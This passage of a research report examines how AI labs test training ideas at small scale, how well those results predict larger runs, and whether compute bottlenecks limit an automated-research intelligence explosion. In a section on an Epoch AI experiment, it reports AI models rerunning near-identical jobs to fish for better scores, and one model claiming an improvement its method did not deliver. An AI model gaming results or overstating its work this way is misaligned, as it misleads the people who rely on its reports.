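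Tuning removes a different error. If the team runs an idea with unsuitable settings, every repetition will be wrong in the same direction. Repeating Xin's untuned comparison of two versions of Muon, for example, would only have made the wrong answer more precise. But tuning takes many runs. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings at each size for good predictions. A team that tried that many for every idea could test only about four ideas with 1,000 runs.

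### Testing in stages

A team can test many ideas roughly, discard most of them, and spend the rest of its budget on those that remain. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed one such procedure, successive halving, as a way to choose a model's settings. The procedure divides the budget equally between rounds. In each round, it trains all the remaining candidates for the same time and discards the worse half.

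For example, 16 candidates can share 64 units of compute over four rounds of 16 units. All 16 candidates get 1 unit each, then the best 8 get 2 more each, the best 4 get 4 more, and the best 2 get 8 more. The two finalists each get 15 units of training in total, whereas an equal division would give every candidate 4.

In one theoretical example, where the candidates' final losses are evenly spaced, successive halving needs a budget proportional to about 4n·log₂(n) to guarantee finding the best of n candidates, while dividing the budget equally among them requires n². Successive halving therefore reduces the budget about 25-fold for 1,000 candidates, but not at all for 16. In experiments with small models, equal division took two to eight times as long as successive halving to reach a given error when predicting film ratings, and more than ten times as long on a classification task.

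Successive halving continues each surviving candidate's training run from one round to the next, so it can discard a candidate that starts slowly and finishes well. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that no method can rule this out without knowing how fast each candidate's loss will settle. The problem also arises in training language models, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross late in training.

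A scaling ladder increases the size of the model between rounds. The team tests many ideas in small models, then trains new, larger models with the ideas that did best. In the selection model, spending half of the original budget on 500 small runs and the other half on medium runs of the best 50 ideas would give an expected gain of about 2.4σ, compared with 2.01σ for the best single-stage plan. Dividing the budget between small, medium and large runs would give about 2.5σ. Both estimates assume that errors at different model sizes are unrelated, but the two-stage figure hardly changes if the errors are moderately correlated.

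Plant breeders work in much the same way, screening many plants imprecisely and then fewer plants more precisely. The number of candidates in a resource-intensive stage still matters. *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* simulated livestock breeding with a total of 14,000 test offspring. Breeders made the most progress by testing 112 candidates with 125 offspring each, whether or not the earlier genetic screening was accurate.

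However, extra stages can't make up for poor tests. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a company using one test with a correlation of 0.9 had to screen 14 molecules for each success. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, it had to screen 70. Adding a second test can lower the success rate if its results closely match the first test's but predict the final outcome poorly. A ladder whose steps are all far below the target scale could have this weakness.

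### An example of a scaling ladder

Google used a ladder of experiments to discover Lion, an optimizer that updates each weight using only the sign of an averaged gradient. Chen, Liang and colleagues (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023) wrote optimizers as short programs and, starting from AdamW, searched for better ones by randomly changing the best programs so far. Each test took less than 20 minutes on one chip. Every search used 100 chips for about three days and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only a tenth had to be run because most were duplicates. Running many tests was not enough on its own, since the best of more than 2 million random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

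The target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than the search tasks, so Chen and colleagues added intermediate steps. They tried the most promising programs on a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the reference optimizer went on to a task a hundred times larger.

They also found that searching for longer could make the result worse. Scores on the small tasks kept rising while scores on a task about 500 times larger began to fall, a pattern they call meta-overfitting. This happened about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another. Searches that overfitted later tended to find optimizers that worked better on larger tasks.

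The selection formula can't produce this effect, because in it testing more ideas always raises the expected gain as long as ρ is positive. But the formula uses the same ρ for ordinary and exceptional results, whereas a long search finds more and more programs that exploit peculiarities of the small tasks. Among the top-scoring programs, a better score may no longer indicate a better optimizer. The values of 1.93σ and 3.08σ for 10,000 ideas may therefore be too high, especially when software generates the ideas.

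Lion had mixed success. Chen and colleagues reported that it cut pretraining compute by up to five times for image models and up to two times on small collections of text. On a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, however, it did not improve language models' loss. Wen and colleagues later found that it saved little or no compute compared with a well-tuned AdamW. The ladder removed many bad optimizers, but it did not reliably find one that improved large language models.

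A rule that promotes only ideas that beat the reference algorithm will discard any whose advantage appears only at larger scales. A ladder that used this rule and started at 10^15 FLOP would have rejected eSEN, the molecular network that overtakes GemNet-OC in larger runs. A team with a larger budget can start the ladder higher or keep some losing ideas for another round.

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, described similar problems on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in 2024. His team tried ideas at several scales and looked at the trends, but some trends did not hold. Changes that helped small models could hurt large ones. He gave this as one reason to keep training big models as well as running experiments. A team that improves its algorithms only at small scale may adopt methods that don't scale, and won't find out until it trains a large model.

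### Whether compute can replace research taste

Research taste is the ability to pick promising ideas before testing them. Forethought argues that more compute may improve a team's taste, or at least reduce how much taste it needs. If a new algorithm's gain grows with scale, then in a larger experiment it more easily exceeds the advantage that a familiar reference algorithm gets from years of careful tuning.

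Suppose an algorithm has a gain of 1.1 at 10^18 FLOP that grows as C^0.1, where C is training compute, so the gain reaches 2 at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Suppose also that the team's first version has poor settings that make it use 1.3 times as much compute as necessary, which is well within the range of tuning errors in published comparisons. At 10^18 FLOP the team measures a gain of 0.85 and may well drop the idea. At 4 × 10^20 FLOP it measures about 1.5, which is hard to ignore. A researcher with excellent taste might have kept working on the idea after the small experiment, but the team doesn't need that taste if it can run the larger one.

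Forethought makes the same point by imagining that nobody had discovered the Transformer. Someone who built a poorly tuned one in 2026 might find it 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and would still notice the improvement. These numbers rest on the uncertain extrapolation from small LSTMs, but the argument holds as long as the gain is much larger than the tuning error.

One reply is that researchers can find a growing gain with small experiments if they look at the trend. In the example above, the badly tuned version would show gains of about 0.53 at 10^16 FLOP, 0.67 at 10^17 and 0.85 at 10^18. All are below 1, but the gain rises by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. A team that extrapolated this trend would expect the algorithm to overtake the reference at about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. The runs at 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP would together use only 11% as much compute as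 the run at 10^18.

Some historical evidence supports this reply. The first published experiments on Transformers, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention used roughly 10^19 FLOP or less, about one ten-millionth of the compute used in the largest training runs today. However, these are among the most successful ideas in the field, and large gains are the easiest to notice in small experiments. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about ideas that improve efficiency by only a factor of 1.2.

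The trend also has to be real. In the example, the tuning error was the same at every scale, so it lowered the line without changing its slope. If the settings became less suitable as models grew, and the waste rose by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute, the measured gain would look constant. In Xin's experiments, tuning even reversed the trend. Extrapolation can therefore save much compute, but it requires careful tuning at several sizes and confidence that the slope will persist, both of which a large run tests directly.

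Better information about an idea is also no help if the team never tries it. The selection model can represent taste in choosing which ideas to try as a first stage that uses no compute. Suppose the team has 10,000 ideas and enough compute for 100 medium runs. If it chooses 100 ideas at random, it can expect a gain of 2.01σ. If its researchers first rank all 10,000 by judgement, and their ranking has a correlation of just 0.3 with the true gains, testing the top 100 gives about 2.7σ, more than the 2.59σ that a team choosing at random would get from ten times the budget.

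The same judgement adds about 0.7σ with 100 medium runs and only 0.4σ with 1,000. It adds nothing to the choice of what to test once the team can test all 10,000 ideas. More experiments can therefore replace this kind of taste, but larger experiments can't, because judgement still adds 0.7σ when the 100 runs are large. Forethought's argument is stronger for the judgement researchers need when a result is ambiguous than for their choice of what to try.

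Douglas said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that many researchers have long lists of ideas, and that the hard part is deciding which to explore with very imperfect information. He thought both compute and taste limited Gemini's progress more than engineering work did.

### Taste as something researchers learn

In *You can't skip exploration*, Sourbut (2025) treats compute and taste as separate inputs to research. The essay distinguishes how many experiments researchers can run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. If these factors multiply, doubling the number of experiments doubles what a team learns, and so does choosing experiments that are useful twice as often. A team with good taste would then benefit more from extra compute than a team with poor taste.

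In Sourbut's account, though, taste itself depends on compute over time. Researchers learn which experiments will be informative mainly by running experiments and seeing the results. Textbooks and conversations with experts help, but convey only part of that experience. General habits such as curiosity and careful planning carry over between fields, but knowing which ideas are promising mostly does not. Sourbut compares taste to capital that loses value, because intuitions become outdated as research moves on, which can happen quickly in AI.

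A large budget may also improve a team's research taste. A team that regularly trains large models can learn what tends to fail in them, whereas intuitions developed only on small models may not apply at the target scale. A cut in compute would reduce the number of experiments immediately and weaken the team's taste more gradually. These are plausible consequences of the theory, but Sourbut does not measure how fast researchers gain or lose taste.

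Small experiments finish sooner, so a researcher can run ten in a row and use each result to choose the next. Spending the same compute on one long run gives a single, more reliable result. Douglas said that the best researchers he had seen were set apart by how quickly they could try experiments at small scale. The selection model leaves out this advantage because it fixes the list of ideas in advance and tests them all at once.

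Comparing rich and poor laboratories can't easily separate these effects, because rich laboratories also hire different people. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. They also suggest testing how well algorithms developed in small runs work in large ones. Limiting the size of individual runs for some groups and the number of runs for others would show which kind of compute matters more. Comparing the resulting algorithms at the frontier would be expensive. Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether an innovation works there takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

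## How well small experiments predict results at larger scale

To measure how often small experiments give misleading results, researchers train the same candidates at small and large sizes and check whether the same ones perform best. The most careful published tests stop at about 1 billion parameters, and a run at that size uses less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the largest current runs.

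### Choosing training data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each combination of size and text. For all 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark scores in small models also did so at 1 billion parameters. The better collection at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

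All the models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew as the square of model size. A fully trained 150-million-parameter model used about 2% as much compute as the largest. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used in the small experiment. If small and large results follow a joint normal distribution, getting 80% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between them. A correlation of 0.5 would give 67%, and 0.95 would give 90%.

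Some of the errors come from chance. When 1-billion-parameter models were trained repeatedly on the same text, their scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If two text collections truly differed by 1 point, one run on each would identify the better collection only 64% of the time at that level of noise, even with no change in scale. Three runs on each would raise this to 73%.

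A ranking at one size also can't show that one collection will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the 80% success rate that this is relatively rare. However, the trends they observed often crossed, and they found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset, whereas a company would tune its large model's settings to the data. They compared 23 datasets, using models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the larger models separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between small-model and large-model results was below 0.75 when the small models used the usual learning rates, but rose above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

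On the same assumption of normality, those correlations correspond to ranking about 78% and 88% of pairs correctly. The result Wang and colleagues consider poor is therefore about as good as the one Magnusson and colleagues call a strong baseline. Whether that accuracy is good enough depends on how much a wrong choice would raise the loss. A team that used the usual learning rates to shortlist a few datasets could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset. That difference is about seven times the improvement Wen and colleagues got from changing AdamW's batch size and warm-up.

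Rankings can change over a small range of model sizes too. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how many times to train a model on the same Wikipedia-derived text. With 35 million parameters, 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million, the loss was 0.139 nats lower with 24 passes. Because the best number of passes had changed, measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have prevented the wrong choice for the larger one.

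### Architectures

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) found similar reversals between architectures in an earlier study, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The losses below are for seven of the architectures at four sizes. Most of the "small" models have 60 to 80 million parameters, and most of the "XL" ones have 2 to 3 billion.

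| Architecture | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Transformer with mixture of softmaxes | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Transformer with gated linear units | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1.61 |
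| Lightweight convolutions | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Of the 21 pairs of models, 13 have the same order at the XL size as at the small size, seven reverse, and one is tied at XL. Five of the seven reversals involve the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. Tay and colleagues say they scaled its largest version badly. Without the Switch Transformer, 12 of the 14 untied pairs keep their order. The comparison is rough because models of the same nominal size did not use the same compute. For example, the XL model with a mixture of softmaxes needed about 1.8 times as many operations per forward pass as the ordinary Transformer.

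The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, was slightly better than the ordinary Transformer at a "tiny" size, smaller than any in the table, but worse at every size in the table. The ordinary Transformer improved fastest with scale, although it often wasn't the best at a given size.

Even a correct forecast of loss can lead to a bad choice of model. The XL Funnel Transformer had the same loss as the large ordinary Transformer, but after further training on language-understanding tasks, it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of such tasks, while the ordinary Transformer scored 78.3. This is a counterexample to Lourie and colleagues' assumption that models trained on the same data with equal loss are equally capable.

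Lourie and colleagues used small models to revisit whether a Transformer should normalize its signals before or after each layer's main calculation, a question that researchers had taken nearly three years to settle. They tried at least 128 combinations of settings for each design at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters. The comparison took about as much compute as five runs with 1 billion parameters.

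Normalizing first scaled better over the sizes Lourie and colleagues tested, which matches current practice. The forecast for larger models depended on whether both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss. With the same loss, normalizing first remained better, but with separate losses, the fitted curves implied that normalizing afterwards would eventually perform better. They chose normalizing first partly because it was easier to tune. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, which makes this a weaker test than predicting the outcome of an open question.

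For optimizers, the dispute over Muon raises the same difficulty, because poorly scaled settings can look like a gain that fades.

### Training after pretraining

The largest reversal comes from methods that train a finished language model further. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight such methods on models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Five of them were tested at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of the five, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate correct solutions, and the other four use examples of better and worse answers.

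| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Only IPO and KTO kept their relative order, so the smaller model predicted one of the ten pairs correctly. Much of the reversal, which Li attributes to scale, comes from how the models formatted their answers, because the scores count only answers in the expected format. With more lenient scoring, SimPO's result at 7 billion parameters falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, and supervised fine-tuning's rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%.

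Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, at 7 billion parameters. LoRA made little difference to the results at 3 billion, so it probably does not explain the reversal, but Li could not test full training at 7 billion.

A form of reinforcement learning scored highest at 1.5 billion parameters, with 58.0%, but Li did not run it on the larger models, so the study doesn't establish whether its advantage would last. Khatri and colleagues ran more informative experiments on reinforcement learning, and found that some choices that slow early progress lead to better final results.

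### Making small experiments more reliable

A better measure of performance can improve choices based on small experiments without any extra training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that small models often do no better than chance on benchmarks. Suppose better data raises the probability a model assigns to the right answer from 1% to 2%, while a wrong answer remains the most likely. The model's accuracy doesn't change, but its probabilities show the improvement.

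Magnusson and colleagues used these probabilities from models trained with 0.01% of the target compute to rank more than 80% of pairs correctly on several benchmarks. These included two coding tests that were too hard for the small models to show any useful difference in accuracy. Using probabilities did not improve predictions for two mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy became the better guide close to the target scale.

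How well small experiments predict a larger model's benchmark results depends partly on the benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio. Experiments using 100,000 times less compute than the target run gave useful predictions for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly predictable even from models near the target size.

For comparing datasets, the low learning rates that Wang and colleagues recommend avoid much of the tuning. Their explanation starts with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in validation loss is approximately

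−η·a + (η²/2)·c

where a measures how closely the training gradient matches the gradient on the validation text, and c measures the effect of curvature in the loss. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and c = 8, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and c = 4. With η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.06 for A and 0.07 for B, so B looks better. With η = 0.01, it falls by 0.0096 for A and 0.0088 for B, so A looks better.

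At a low learning rate the first term dominates, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues it gave nearly the same ranking as full tuning. They suggest learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The method favours training text that resembles the validation text, so the choice of validation text matters. It would also help little in comparing optimizers, which differ in how they take larger steps.

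Comparing models requires careful tuning at each size. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the error left after trying M random combinations of settings shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of settings that matter. Trying ten times as many combinations cuts the error 100-fold if γ is 1, but only about threefold if γ is 4. They found that γ fell towards 1 as models grew, so they recommend many runs at small sizes and fewer at large ones. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run reduced the squared error of their predictions by 98%.

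Testing several model sizes can reveal a trend, but evidence is mixed on whether fitting that trend improves decisions. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to their results, and none was better for choosing datasets than ranking them at a single size with the same compute. Fitting a scaling law requires runs at several sizes, which use part of the compute budget, and the fit magnifies errors in those runs. Lourie and colleagues successfully predicted losses across about one order of magnitude, but when they refitted the law to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the measured sizes and diverged far beyond them. They recommend testing a few widely separated sizes rather than many similar ones.

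The choice of runs also affects the trend. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares ways of predicting the best model size at ten times the target scale used in its main tests. The search method CARBS gave worse predictions because it concentrates on settings close to the best found so far. A search that is good at finding the best small model may therefore be a poor way to learn how models scale.

None of these methods can show from small models alone that a result will hold in large ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that researchers have to check this with experiments at larger scale.

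### How laboratories test ideas before large runs

OpenAI began large "derisking runs" about a year before the main training run for GPT-4.5, according to an account on timewell.jp. The team started from GPT-4's known configuration and added new elements one at a time to see whether each kept its benefit as scale grew. According to the account, they did this because promising small-scale results tend to disappear or reverse in larger models.

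Adding changes one at a time makes a failure easier to trace, but it can lead researchers to reject changes that help only in combination, and each check requires a large training run. The team mainly measured success by loss on held-out text. One speaker quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* explained that ordinary tests become less meaningful for a model that has trained on the whole internet.

The Allen Institute for AI has published a "model ladder" for its open OLMo models, which Magnusson and colleagues used in *DataDecide*. A user chooses a model size and a number of tokens per parameter, and the ladder sets the batch size and learning rate using rules from earlier research. The ladder's developers chose the number of layers and their widths by hand for each size. The ladder makes runs at different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't tune settings separately for each candidate.

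Wang and colleagues describe how AI companies can choose the wrong dataset when they split the work between two teams. One team ranks datasets using small models with identical settings, then recommends the winner to the other team, which tunes the large model. The first team may reject a dataset that would have been best after tuning.

### Compute without good selection

A large experiment budget doesn't help much if researchers choose or carry out their ideas badly. In October 2026, an Epoch AI experiment gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new method for training language models after pretraining. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and neither AI model had seen their paper.

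At equal training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. A more generous comparison, which ignored how slow Sol's method was, gave 35%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed that it did. Both models also spent part of their compute repeating almost identical runs until they got better scores by chance, which improved the reported results but not the methods. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

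These results don't isolate research taste, because some of the original shortfall may have come from poor implementation. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not match its result. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. However, Fable 5.1's decision to abandon SDPO looks like a failure of judgement, since a poor first version of a good idea can easily perform worse than a well-tuned alternative.

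SDPO was also a demanding comparison, because it is a successful published method and many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably fail to invent anything as good. Epoch AI gave both models the same budget on a single task, so the experiment can't show how much a larger budget would have helped.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper. They completed the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

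None of these studies gives researchers different compute budgets and measures how good their choices are. Ho and Whitfill proposed such an experiment in 2025, but none appears to have been published yet. The closest design is a pilot by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a training script. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

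## Research progress when compute is cut or held fixed

A team that loses compute has to run fewer or smaller experiments. How much this slows its research depends on how well careful thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for output in terms of inputs. In models of AI research, the output Y is the speed at which algorithms improve, and the inputs are the research compute budget, K, and research labor, L.

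### Two formulas for research output

The Cobb-Douglas form gives each input a fixed exponent:

Y = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

If γ is 0.5, ten times the compute always makes research about 3.2 times as fast. With enough extra labor, a team can make up for any loss of compute except a total loss.

The CES form (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is more flexible:

Y = (γ·K^s + (1−γ)·L^s)^(1/s), with s = 1 − 1/σ

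Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, research can continue even without compute. When σ is below 1, s is negative, so the labor term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and fixed compute caps Y. If K and L both start at 1 and γ is 0.5, even unlimited labor can't raise research speed above 0.5^(1/s) times its starting value, which is 5.7 times for a σ of 0.71.

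The results below use the same starting point:

| σ | Slowdown from a fivefold cut in compute | Slowdown from a 100-fold cut | Speedup from 1,000 times the labor | Greatest possible speedup from labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.5 | 26 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.4 | 17 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 330 | no limit |

The choice of formula matters little for a fivefold cut in compute but a great deal when one input changes by a factor of 1,000, as labor might if AI systems took over the research.

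The Cobb-Douglas model is a good enough approximation for moderate cuts in compute. With a compute exponent between 0.43 and 0.5, a fivefold cut slows human-led research by a factor of about 2.0 to 2.2 (5^0.43 to 5^0.5).

Fully automated research would slow more, because the researchers also run on chips. A fivefold cut would leave a fifth of the compute for experiments and a fifth as many automated researchers. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort, so five times as many might provide only √5 times as much labor. In that case, with exponents of 0.5 for both compute and labor, research would slow by a factor of 5^0.5 × 5^0.25, or about 3.3. The factor might be nearer 3.5 if the remaining researchers also had to run more slowly.

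These exponents are educated guesses, and the formulas cover only the search for new algorithms. If the cut also shrinks the largest training runs, the scale-dependent algorithms that developers already use will save less compute.

### Automated researchers with no new chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research and find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) weigh these two effects using r, the return to research effort. Each time cumulative effort doubles, algorithmic efficiency doubles r times. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below.

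Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else limited progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the compute available for experiments could limit it. In the Cobb-Douglas form, if only labor grows, the relevant return is (1−γ)·r. Ho and Whitfill put compute's exponent, γ, at about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. This reduces the estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain the feedback loop.

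Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for other values of σ. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

F is the CES formula, θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. After automation, L grows in proportion to A, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more researchers. With K fixed, an explosion requires:

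- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1
- φ + (1−γ)·λ > 1 if σ equals 1
- φ > 1 if σ is below 1

Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.9 and γ is 0.5. The three sums are then 1.3, 0.85 and 0.4, so an explosion happens only if σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible because it would let a constant number of human researchers produce an explosion without help from AI.

### Estimating substitution from company data

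To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company minimizes its costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies increased their compute per employee by even more than the price change. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data, which would make labor and compute good substitutes.

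Their second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its frontier training runs. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Frontier runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to wages. This version estimates σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.42). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

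An explosion is therefore plausible if researchers don't need larger experiments as frontier models grow, and very unlikely if they do. More efficient algorithms let a team train more models of a given capability on the same chips. This helps if experiments can stay at that capability level, but not if each one has to use a fixed fraction of the frontier run's compute.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate. With equal weights on the two inputs, the first estimate, a σ of 2.58, also implies that a team that lost all its compute would slow down only about threefold, which is hard to believe in a field that depends on experiments.

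However, the second estimate is also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so the estimate depends on how headcounts changed with wages, compute prices and training runs. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. This could affect the estimates if the true ratio changed over time, but not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

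Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They add that updating the estimates for automated research would require knowing how much compute companies use to run AI systems as researchers, and that there are no public data on this.

### How much compute past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used in the original papers' experiments for each of 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, and the FlashAttention experiments used 6 × 10^20 FLOP. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a model to check the result. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which splits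 a model's training across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. Limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half the innovations, and so would limiting researchers to eight H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, eight H100s could repeat all the Transformer paper's experiments in about three and a half hours.

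However, among innovations that required non-negligible compute, the amount required grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would require 10^24 FLOP, and a strict compute limit would then block more of them.

Published papers leave out failed attempts and most of the later work that confirms an idea in large models, so Barnett's totals understate what researchers spent. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. The count also gives a small improvement the same weight as the Transformer. It shows whether an innovation would have been possible under a compute limit, while the production functions describe how quickly researchers would have found it. A fivefold cut could halve the speed of research without making any of the 36 innovations impossible.

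Labor seems to have been the main constraint in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. In July 2026, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six improvements, which had taken them about 140 hours and added up to a 9.8% speedup. METR combined these interviews with an AI model's estimates for the other records, and estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. The cost stayed about the same while the training time fell by half.

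The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

The $2,500 figure is very uncertain, partly because it leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and reading. The contest is also unusually favorable to labor, because contributors can run a full test at the target scale in two minutes, which researchers working on frontier models can't do.

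Even on this small task, compute became the main expense once AI agents did the work. METR gave several models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training further, and experiments took 70 to 90% of the money in most runs. The best two models sped up the training by about 1 to 1.5%. METR thinks its set-up led the agents to waste compute, but the result fits the general pattern that when labor becomes cheap, the other input limits progress.

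### Why scale-dependent gains make an explosion less likely

Production functions include compute as an input to experiments. If efficiency gains depend on scale, compute also determines how much each discovery improves efficiency. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that existing models of a software intelligence explosion leave this out. In these models, past efficiency improvements come from research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments, but part of the improvement came from using a few known algorithms in larger training runs. That part would stop if training compute were fixed, so the models overstate what research effort can achieve alone.

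Tadepalli's model shows how much this could matter. In the model, an explosion requires AI systems to become able to do more kinds of research tasks fast enough, and to become efficient enough that the same chips supply much more research. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The central estimate for the return on efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, and it relies on progress measured while training runs were growing. Forethought's comparison gives a doubling time of 13 months at fixed compute instead of 7. Adjusting Tadepalli's estimate by that ratio would lower it to about 0.6. This correction is rough, but any reduction of more than 0.07 would put the estimate below the threshold. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

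There are also reasons to raise the estimate. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year once later training stages are included, while many earlier analyses assumed threefold. Because the return depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, using tenfold would roughly double the returns those analyses estimated. Better data may also have produced much of the progress, and Ho thinks automated researchers might keep improving data and training tasks without larger training runs. Ho still concludes that an explosion is less likely than it seemed before considering scale-dependence.

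According to Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback loop is currently too weak to sustain itself. They calculate that a one-point rise in their capability index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to sustain the loop. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

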